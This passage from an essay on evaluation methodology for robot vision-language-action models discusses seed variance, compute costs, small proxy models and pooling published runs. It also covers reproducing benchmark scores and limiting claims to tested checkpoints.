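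Some recent studies separate luck in training from luck in evaluation. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a change to a robot model that takes images and instructions as input. On the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, the changed model's success rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of a baseline with the same amount of further training, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.4 points. The study reports additional training seeds separately instead of pooling their episodes. On one group of tasks, the models trained with those seeds succeeded 90.5%, 89.6% and 90.3% of the time, so changing only the seed can shift the success rate by about a point.

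*In-Context VLA* (2026) trained three methods with three seeds each and used Welch's test, which is better than relying on one seed. It also concludes that the new method varies less between runs, but three runs per method are too few to establish that.

### When thirty seeds cost too much

The strongest objection to these standards is the amount of computation and time they require. Agarwal and colleagues needed 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time for their Atari study, and many robot models take far more computation per run than an Atari agent. Physical tests also take people's time. Abuelsamen's proposed protocol requires 942 trials to compare two policies on three tasks, which takes about 16 hours, excluding repairs. Even that protocol requires only three training seeds, and it reports their results as a range rather than an interval.

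One answer is to run the main comparison on smaller models. *MINERVA* (2026) trained a policy with fewer than a million parameters that succeeded in 94.6% of episodes over 89 LIBERO tasks. Training such a network 30 times is realistic for many teams. But the effect being tested may depend on model size. On the LIBERO-Plus variants, a network with five million parameters scored ten points higher, mostly because it performed better with new objects and layouts. The small policy also receives a task number instead of the instruction, so it can't test a method that improves language understanding. A few full-size runs should check whether the effect has the same direction and a similar magnitude.

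A team can also spread its runs over more tasks. This gives a better estimate of the average gain, but one run per task is too few to tell where the method helps. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that in physical tests, adding sites may help more than adding training seeds when results differ mainly between sites.

When teams publish the data from every run, others can combine them into a larger sample than one team could produce alone. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs, and Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks to require the result of every episode. If five teams each published three baseline runs made with the same protocol, the combined sample would have 15. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) shows why it is necessary to check that the protocols match. It reports the outcome of every episode, and it began by trying to reproduce the published scores of seven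 robot policies. Six came within 1.9 points. The seventh, SmolVLA, succeeded 76.4% of the time instead of 87.3%, because its developers had trained the public checkpoint on an eighth of the data samples used for the published result.

If none of this is possible, the team can limit its claim to the checkpoint it tested. *LeapBot-JAC* (2026) used one training seed and calls the differences it reports descriptive. It also notes that its four rounds of 50 physical trials are not independent training seeds. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran each policy through the benchmark three times and states that these repeats used the same checkpoint.

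In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous benchmark comparison often takes more computation than researchers have, and that calls for better practice have therefore had little effect. They want researchers to add experiments designed to explain how an algorithm behaves instead of ranking it. For an adaptation method, researchers could test on a small problem whether the policy responds to the new signal, which may take far fewer runs than showing a gain on 26 tasks.

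Part of the disagreement is about how many runs a sound comparison needs. Jordan and colleagues earlier recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task for algorithms that need no tuning. Agarwal and colleagues instead aim to evaluate methods after tuning, and their coverage tests suggest that ten runs per task can give a usable interval for an average over many tasks. That interval leaves out the uncertainty from tuning and from the choice of tasks. Accounting for this uncertainty is part of the reason more rigorous designs need so much computation.

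Explanatory experiments can't replace benchmarks entirely, because an engineer choosing between two complete methods still has to know which performs better. Jiang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, consider the existing benchmarks useful for debugging and for comparing a method with its own earlier versions. For a method too expensive to train 30 times, a small experiment on how it works, together with a modest benchmark result and an interval that doesn't understate the uncertainty, is more convincing than a narrow lead on a leaderboard.
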